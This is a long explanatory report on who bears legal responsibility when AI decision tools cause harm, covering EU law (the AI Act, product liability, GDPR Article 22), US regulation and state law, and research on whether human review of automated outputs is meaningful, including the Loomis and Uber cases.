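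Police forces must follow extra rules when they search recorded images for a suspect's face. They need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The exception is when they are first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that legally harms a person solely on the system's output. Clearview's terms similarly call for independent investigation before an officer relies on a result "for any legal purpose", but a breach of the contract concerns only Clearview. Clearview faces a more basic problem in Europe, where the Act has since February 2025 banned systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and a police force could not make such a system lawful by accepting responsibility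 for it.

### When the deploying organisation becomes the provider

A buyer that changes a system or its purpose can become its provider under the law and take on all of a vendor's duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen.

A buyer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, but the Act lets the parties agree otherwise. A hospital group that wants its own logo on the screens can therefore leave the provider's obligations with the vendor by contract. Of the three ways a buyer can become the provider, this is the only one for which the Act allows such an agreement.

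A buyer also becomes the provider by making a *substantial modification*, which broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for when it assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. When the hospital in the earlier example lowers its alert threshold, the change should not count if the vendor made the threshold adjustable and tested the range. Retraining the software on the hospital's own records probably would count, unless the vendor had planned for that too. The boundary is hard to draw for products that change all the time, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on it.

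The remaining way to become a provider is to give a system a new, high-risk purpose. A hospital might connect a general-purpose language model to its records and ask it to rank emergency patients by urgency. The model's developer did not sell it for triage, so the hospital becomes the provider of a triage system and has to assess and document that system, though it did not build the underlying model.

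The original provider must normally help in such cases. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, so the hospital can lose this help because of one sentence in the vendor's terms. OpenAI's general statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment might be clear enough to remove the duty, though it does not mention the AI Act's categories.

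A vendor that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model and the model's supplier must specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of this duty and of the duty to cooperate subject to fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

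### Dates, older systems and guidance

The same law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. A hospital whose software might fall into both groups should plan for the earlier date.

A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the dates matter for purchases made now. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore install scoring software in 2027 and use it for years without any of the duties in Article 26, while a police force with a system of the same age would have to comply by the 2030 deadline. A private buyer that wants those protections sooner has to put them in the contract.

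Deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since the July amendments they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. At Kenwood, the district could not produce attendance logs for its training, so its compliance with even this modest duty would have been in question.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk under the Act. Hogan Lovells notes that they don't cover what providers and deployers must do, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on those obligations. None of this guidance is binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

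The Commission's separate guidelines on labelling AI content, published on 12 November 2026, help to identify the deployer. Under their test, quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for "the manner of the actual use". Technical control is not necessary. The Kenwood school district would be a deployer under this test, since it chose the software and decided how to use it. The police are harder to classify because, on the published account, they did not choose the system or its settings. If the police were not a deployer, the organisation that sent the officers would have none of the Act's deployer duties, even if the software were high-risk.

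### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act lets regulators act against a company, but it does not provide for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for physical harm. Under *product liability*, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

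The directive covers products that come onto the market, or into use, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive originally gave the wrong date, which left a one-day gap between the two until a correction in May 2026.

The new text expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice. An injured patient could therefore sue the company that sold the deterioration software. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and this could include the developer of a language model inside the software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases a warehousing and delivery company. A distributor is liable if it cannot name one of these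 companies, or its own supplier, within a month.

A hospital that only uses the software is not on this list. It joins the list if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies the vendor's software without the vendor's consent and then puts it into service.

The directive covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data that the person does not use professionally, along with resulting losses such as missed wages. It gives no compensation for an arrest, a refused loan or unequal treatment on their own. If the events at Kenwood had happened in the EU and a court had found the software defective, Taki Allen could have claimed under the directive for a diagnosed trauma, but not for the loss of his liberty or the humiliation alone.

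A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. The hospital's software misses 20 of the 100 patients who deteriorate, but a missed case would probably not be enough to make the software defective, since nobody is entitled to expect a warning system to catch every case. A patient would have a much better claim if an update had reduced sensitivity from 80% to 50%. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the sale, but not if the cause is a software update within their control.

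Patients will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside a model, but the directive eases their burden of proof. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply or if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. The documents that the AI Act requires vendors to keep may therefore become a patient's main evidence.

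Article 15 stops any contract, including those in the previous section, from excluding or limiting a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. Article 13 keeps the vendor fully liable to that person even when somebody else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defect makes the software mark an alert "low urgency", the nurse skips the check that the contract requires, and the patient suffers €400,000 of damage, the patient can claim the whole amount from the vendor. The nurse's omission is no defence, because the nurse is a third party.

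After the vendor has paid the injured person, national law decides whether it can recover some of the money from the hospital. Article 15 protects only the injured person, so an indemnity clause between the companies can still work. The vendor therefore could not use the hospital's review clause against the patient, but the clause could still cost the hospital €400,000. The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree by contract never to seek repayment from that company.

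EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and a deploying organisation should check whether its country has done so. Without a national law, a directive does not normally give one private party rights against another, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. In a country that missed the date, an injured patient might have to rely on older product law, under which it was less certain that software counted as a product.

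The directive does not cover a hospital or police force that uses a sound product carelessly. Claims against such organisations depend on national negligence law, under which the claimant usually has to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made these claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. An affected person in Europe may therefore find it easier to sue the company that made the software than the organisation that acted on its output.

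### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Some laws apply only if a person has no real part in the decision, so the quality of human review determines which rules the parties must follow. The clearest example is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person usually has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

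Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. A hospital whose nurses acted on all 575 alerts, although 495 were false, would struggle to show that their review was more than a token gesture. However, most alerts lead only to a bedside visit, which is hardly the significant effect that Article 22 requires. The article would matter much more if the score decided who got the last intensive care bed.

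The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a vendor can have legal duties over its scores even when the buyer makes the decision, contrary to what vendors had long assumed. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

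The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was poor. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender were treated as making a decision, applicants would be left with a gap in protection: they could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

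The ruling does not define "strongly" as a percentage, and a score falls outside Article 22 if the recipient gives it limited weight. An agency therefore cannot tell whether Article 22 covers its scores without knowing how much its customers rely on them. If a lender claims to review every case but follows the score in 99% of them, the agency may be in breach of a duty that both companies thought they had avoided. The agency therefore has a practical reason to ask customers for their override rates.

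The reasoning applies less easily to the hospital. SCHUFA collects data for its own business and decides for itself how to score people. A vendor that processes patients' records on a hospital's instructions is usually a *processor* under the GDPR, working for the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The hospital would then normally be the decision-maker. A vendor that pooled several hospitals' data and scored patients for its own purposes would be much more like SCHUFA.

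The GDPR also covers some harm that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. A person can claim compensation for non-material damage, such as distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. Each controller or processor responsible for the damage is liable to that person for all of it, and can then recover the others' shares. As with product liability, a contract between vendor and buyer affects only how they split the compensation between themselves.

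In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A confidentiality clause in the vendor's terms cannot override these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to make automated decisions easier to justify where a contract is involved, so organisations that rely on its details should check the current text.

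Under the AI Act, a system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk label if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only prepares material for a person's own assessment. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things about them such as their health, finances or behaviour. Most risk scores about individuals do this, so few vendors can avoid the label by pointing to a human reviewer.

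### US guidance on software that clinicians can check

American medical device law raises a similar question about the software itself. If software counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the vendor and often has to clear the product before sale. Since 2016 the law has excluded some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, gives the agency's current reading of the exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text.

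Software is exempt from regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart trace. It must use ordinary medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

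The hospital's software almost certainly counts as a device under the FDA's guidance. Its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to find deteriorating patients and alert a professional, and alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

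A clause in the vendor's contract requiring a nurse to verify every alert would not change this, because the nurse would still be short of time. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare prohibit users from relying primarily or solely on the output, in wording that closely resembles the fourth criterion. Such a term may help show what the vendor intends, but it is unlikely to be sufficient for software that raises an alarm at a bedside.

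Whether the FDA enforces device rules against a risk score can depend on how far ahead it predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would still oversee the same software if it predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "time-critical". A vendor whose software predicts deterioration over the next week would therefore have to guess whether the FDA would enforce the rules.

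Software can also count as a device if its vendor discloses too little for reviewers to check its output. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the reader has time. The software still does not qualify for the exclusion, because its vendor does not adequately disclose which information it took from the record, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which factors most influenced the result.

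The guidance is not binding, but the statute it interprets is. The law determines whether a product is a device, and a hospital and a vendor cannot change that by contract.

### State law in Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The original would have imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers to avoid discrimination by their systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

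Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must explain the decision and how to request more information. It must also offer meaningful human review and reconsideration on request, as Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* describes. This gives the affected person a right to review after the decision, while the vendor clauses in the previous section mostly concern review before it.

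Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the law also replaces joint and several liability between developers and deployers with comparative fault. Suppose a person loses $100,000 and a court finds the vendor 30% at fault and the deployer 70%. Under joint and several liability, the person could collect the full $100,000 from either. Under comparative fault, the vendor owes $30,000 and the deployer $70,000, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the person could not recover the vendor's $30,000.

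The new law also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The use clauses in a vendor's terms gain legal weight in Colorado because they help define what the vendor intended. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so an affected person who wants compensation needs a claim under some other law.

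California's AB 316 applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, which Public.Law publishes as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026.

California law bars vendors and deployers from arguing in their defence that an AI model acted by itself. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. For example, a vendor sued over a missed warning could argue that the hospital's nurses skipped the review that the contract required, and the review clause would be useful evidence. The bar therefore makes little difference when a defendant can blame a person.

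### Banks and Congress

Bank regulators once expected banks to check a vendor's model much as they would their own. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that it excludes generative and agentic AI but still applies to other AI models. The guidance therefore still covers conventional credit scores.

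The guidance creates no fixed duty. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a release from one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* adds that regulators can still criticise a bank if its weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Banks must also comply with statutes, which regulators cannot relax through guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if it relied on a bought score that it does not understand.

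No federal statute sets out who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so some of the caps in the previous section might be unenforceable under it. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would keep professionals such as doctors responsible when they use AI tools, and would protect developers from many lawsuits over that use if the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

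Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027. Until Congress acts, US vendors and hospitals must look mainly to state law to learn which parts of their agreements a court would ignore.

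## What required human review is meant to achieve

Vendors' review clauses, the GDPR and Colorado's new law all call for a person to review automated decisions, but they rarely state what the review should achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe nine roles a person can play in such a decision. They argue that lawmakers who require human review without choosing a role cannot tell afterwards whether the person improved anything.

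### The purposes a reviewer can serve

The most familiar purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud. If they did not answer a questionnaire, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff, so review may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that reviewers can prevent many errors and leave a process too unreliable to trust.

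A reviewer can also add context that the system lacks. Software that estimates surgical risk may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Other cases call for a value judgement, such as whether to act on a score that is statistically accurate because it reflects past discrimination.

Review can give the affected person someone to appeal to, who will listen, give reasons and perhaps change the result. It can slow a decision down, which helps if a fast mistake is hard to undo. It can also establish who is responsible for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues are wary of this last purpose, because an organisation can use a powerless employee as a "liability sponge" to take the blame. They also suspect that many reviewers are there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

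The invented hospital shows how one review can serve some of these purposes and fail others. Suppose the nurse who checks the 575 alerts correctly dismisses 450 of the 495 false ones and wrongly dismisses 2 of the 80 correct ones. That leaves 123 alerts, of which 78 are correct, so precision rises from 14% to 63%. Her review works well as a filter for false alarms, but the hospital now misses 22 deteriorating patients instead of 20.

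| Purpose | How the same review performs |
|---|---|
| Adding context | A dying patient has asked for no more intensive treatment. The nurse checks only whether he is deteriorating, so she confirms the alert. |
| Making value judgements | Two patients with confirmed alerts need the last intensive care bed. Her review does not help to choose between them. |
| Hearing an appeal | A daughter is sure that her father is getting worse. The software has sent no alert, so the nurse has nothing to review. |
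| Slowing the decision | Each check delays treatment for the 78 patients who need it. |
| Fixing who answers | The log shows who dismissed each alert, including the two she got wrong. |

Delay is a drawback in this hospital, but it would have helped at Kenwood High School. The three officials needed only two minutes to cancel the gun alert, but their review failed because the alert messages were not held until it was finished.

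### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, comes close to defining a reviewer's job. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out. It must also supply the system in a way that enables reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

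Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, the hospital's nurses should know that the software misses one deteriorating patient in five, and be able to notice if the number of alerts suddenly doubles.

The Act names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, because people can know about a tendency and still have it. A vendor might try to satisfy it with one page in a training manual.

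**Interpret the output correctly.** The principal at Kenwood could not have done this with the "90%" in the alert.

Reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output. The officials at Kenwood could disregard the alert but not reverse it. This requirement would be hard to meet with a system that sends its output to others before the review ends.

Reviewers need a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a warning system, a safe halt would include notifying every ward that the alerts had stopped and that staff should return to checking patients by hand. Otherwise, nurses would take the lack of alerts as a sign that their patients were well.

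A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. The deploying organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept one in 25. But reviewers comparing the same two similar faces will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check may add little.

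The preamble to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate for them. The exemption removes a second check from some decisions that can lead to a person's detention.

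Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it made nobody responsible for the reviewer and the software as a single system. Vendors had to design for oversight, while deploying organisations only had to follow the instructions. Article 26 of the final version improves on this by also giving deploying organisations duties towards their reviewers. Crootof and colleagues also worried that a law that gives the reviewer ever more abilities, without limiting the workload, can overload that person and make them easier to blame, and this worry still applies.

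### Conditions for meaningful review

Crootof and colleagues propose that a reviewer can fairly be responsible for a decision only if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Their account of NarxCare, a score that American doctors see when they prescribe opioid painkillers, suggests that a reviewer with the authority to disagree with a score must also be free of strong pressure to follow it. The company behind NarxCare insisted that the score did not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribed to a patient with a high score risked prosecution for overprescribing.

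*Meaningful review* therefore has five conditions: skill, information, time, authority and no penalty for disagreeing. If a lack of any one of these leaves the reviewer unable to change the outcome, the review is *nominal*. The AI Act covers some of the conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What the AI Act requires | What the nurse needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reviewers who can interpret the output and have the necessary competence and training | Enough experience to assess a patient without the software |
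| Information | A system whose capacities and limitations reviewers can understand | The readings behind the alert, the patient's notes and the usual share of correct alerts |
| Time | Nothing specific, beyond "support" from the deploying organisation | Perhaps ten minutes for each alert |
| Authority | A system that reviewers can override, and authority from the deploying organisation | Power to dismiss an alert without asking a doctor |
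| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing specific | The same paperwork for dismissing an alert as for accepting one |

Time is probably the easiest condition to neglect, although it is also the simplest to calculate. Reviewing 575 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 96 hours of nursing time. The lower threshold produces 1,080 alerts, so the same staff would have only about five minutes for each, and a meaningful review could become a nominal one without any change in procedure.

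Necessary information may not be passed on further up the supply chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on software that scores job applicants using another company's language model. They found that the model's supplier may not give the software vendor the technical information it needs. Even skilled recruiters may then struggle to oversee the scores.

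The last condition can conflict with good record-keeping. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval before an employee can override a score. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the quicker option for a tired employee. Asking for a short reason whether the employee accepts or overrides the score would remove most of the difference in effort, but it would also add work.

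### Green's case against relying on oversight

Even a reviewer who has all five may not improve the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

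Required human review depends on people doing something they cannot do reliably. Governments adopt algorithms largely because they expect better predictions than their staff can make, and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes. Judging whether a better predictor is wrong in a particular case can be harder than making the prediction oneself. Green cites studies in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice and gained little from explanations.

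This argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the software uses. A nurse can question the patient at the bedside and notice that a sensor has come loose, so she may have information that the software lacks. Green replies that people are also bad at combining a score with other information, because they give more weight to whatever the score emphasises.

The second flaw follows from the first, because requiring review that does not catch errors makes a faulty tool look safe. An agency can praise the algorithm for outperforming people, then answer critics of its mistakes by saying that a person always decides. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion".

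Blame shifts in the same way, from those who supply and adopt a tool to the person who uses it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, their chief blamed the investigation, not the technology. Green notes that the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief and the vendors had put a tool with that record into use.

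The claim that oversight policies lead to worse adoption decisions is plausible but unproven. The documents Green collected show how agencies defend their algorithms, but not how many agencies would have given up an algorithm if they had been unable to promise human review.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for a given kind of decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software became. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. It could rely mainly on software if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. They would also decide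 alone in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

The agency would also need evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

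In the hospital, the proposal would require comparing nurses who use the software with nurses who do not. If nurses alone already notice 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients, the software is useful only if its alerts lead them to some of the other 20. A vendor's figure of 80% sensitivity does not show whether the alerts do this.

The main objection to Green's rule is that unaided people are not a safe default. If the nurses notice only 50 of the 100 patients, more patients may die each month the hospital spends collecting proof. The rule makes most sense for tools that can punish people or take something away from them, and where doing without the tool harms nobody in particular. It suits a medical warning system less well, although a short trial on a few wards would reduce the harm from waiting. Private companies also have no city council to approve their plans, so they would need another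 form of approval.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who protect an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, although they had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to the fact that the manufacturer knew such sensors could ice up and had a programme to replace them, which had not yet reached this aircraft.

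Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that definition, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong. Vendors' review clauses can have the same effect. If the contract describes every output as a lead that someone must verify, any harm from a wrong output counts as a failure to verify.

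The best-known case involving AI is the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was "on the loop", meaning she was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down just before the crash.

US accident investigators reported two months later that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The manufacturer's automatic braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system disabled it when driving the car. Before that report, the police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

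The legal outcome, which came after Elish wrote, fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which had paid compensation to members of Herzberg's family in a settlement soon after the crash. Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person to face criminal charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

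Vasquez deserved some of the blame, though she may have received far more than her share. In their final report, the investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, but the news came out only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Operators seem most exposed to blame when the public looks for a culprit before there is evidence about the system. Reviewers therefore have a personal interest in good logs.

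Some lawyers and researchers want the law to correct the imbalance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human review fails, many of them outside the reviewer's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" the reviewer. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from reviewers to the people who design and supply AI products.

### Reasons to keep people in the loop

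Most of the evidence against reviewers concerns accuracy, but accuracy is only one purpose of review. Someone who has lost a benefit may want an official who will listen and explain, even if that official predicts no better than the software. In *Better Together* (2025), legal researchers argue that oversight can reduce bias and error, and that it makes identifiable people accountable. Green's objections are much weaker against the accountability argument, provided that the person held accountable has enough control to deserve the responsibility.

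Removing human reviewers can also increase errors, as it did with MIDAS, which was wrong far more often without them. People sometimes prevent disasters, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. One success does not show how often people get such decisions right, and distrusting a system can also be dangerous. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain stopped trusting its faulty navigation system and switched to a manual mode that removed some of its safeguards. The ship then collided with another in 2017, killing ten sailors.

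Crootof and colleagues think that people often fail as reviewers because nobody designed the job to suit them. American railway rules require designers of train control systems to allow for operators' limited memory and attention, keep them involved in the task, and warn them early enough to act. These rules are good evidence that regulators can make the reviewer's job more manageable. But such rules are detailed and expensive, and they come from expert agencies that deal with physical accidents. Few school districts or welfare offices could write anything similar.

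Green does not want to remove people either. He thinks better design may help, such as asking reviewers for their own opinion before showing them the score. The disagreement is mostly about what should happen before anyone has tested the arrangement. A deploying organisation can reasonably keep a reviewer to hear appeals and add context while refusing to buy any tool that would be unsafe without one.

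### Whether a warning can replace review

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a less demanding safeguard in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender with similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated his risk as high on all three of its scales.

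The report already contained a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because its vendor, Northpointe, kept the method secret and he could not check its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the scores if they observe certain limits and other independent factors support the decision. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court also required future reports containing the scores to carry written warnings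 about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, possible bias against minority offenders, and the fact that the scores describe groups, not individuals.

Judges already meet most of the conditions for meaningful review. They have training and authority, and nobody punishes them for disagreeing with a score. They mainly lack information. An expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge who is warned that this information is missing still has to guess how far to discount the score. Similarly, a label on all 575 hospital alerts saying that most are false would be accurate, but it would not help the nurse find the 80 that are correct.

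The sentencing in this case suggests that warnings have little effect, and Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment that found only limited effects from Wisconsin-style warnings. Green adds that the court's reasoning is circular. If a score may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway, there is no reason to use it, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Even if the court allows a score to carry some weight without being decisive, that weight can decide a close case, and judges who have seen the score cannot be certain what they would have decided without it.

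A warning can also help the vendor. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* shows that Northpointe announced the ruling under a heading that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The announcement also quoted the condition that judges must observe the limitations, but a busy buyer would remember the heading.

In a concurring opinion, which appears in Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a court using such a tool must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This comes closer to review than a warning does, because the defendant and a higher court can examine and challenge the reasons. A judge can still write good reasons for a decision that simply followed the score, so the record is better at exposing careless reliance than at preventing it.

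## What experiments show about deference to automated advice

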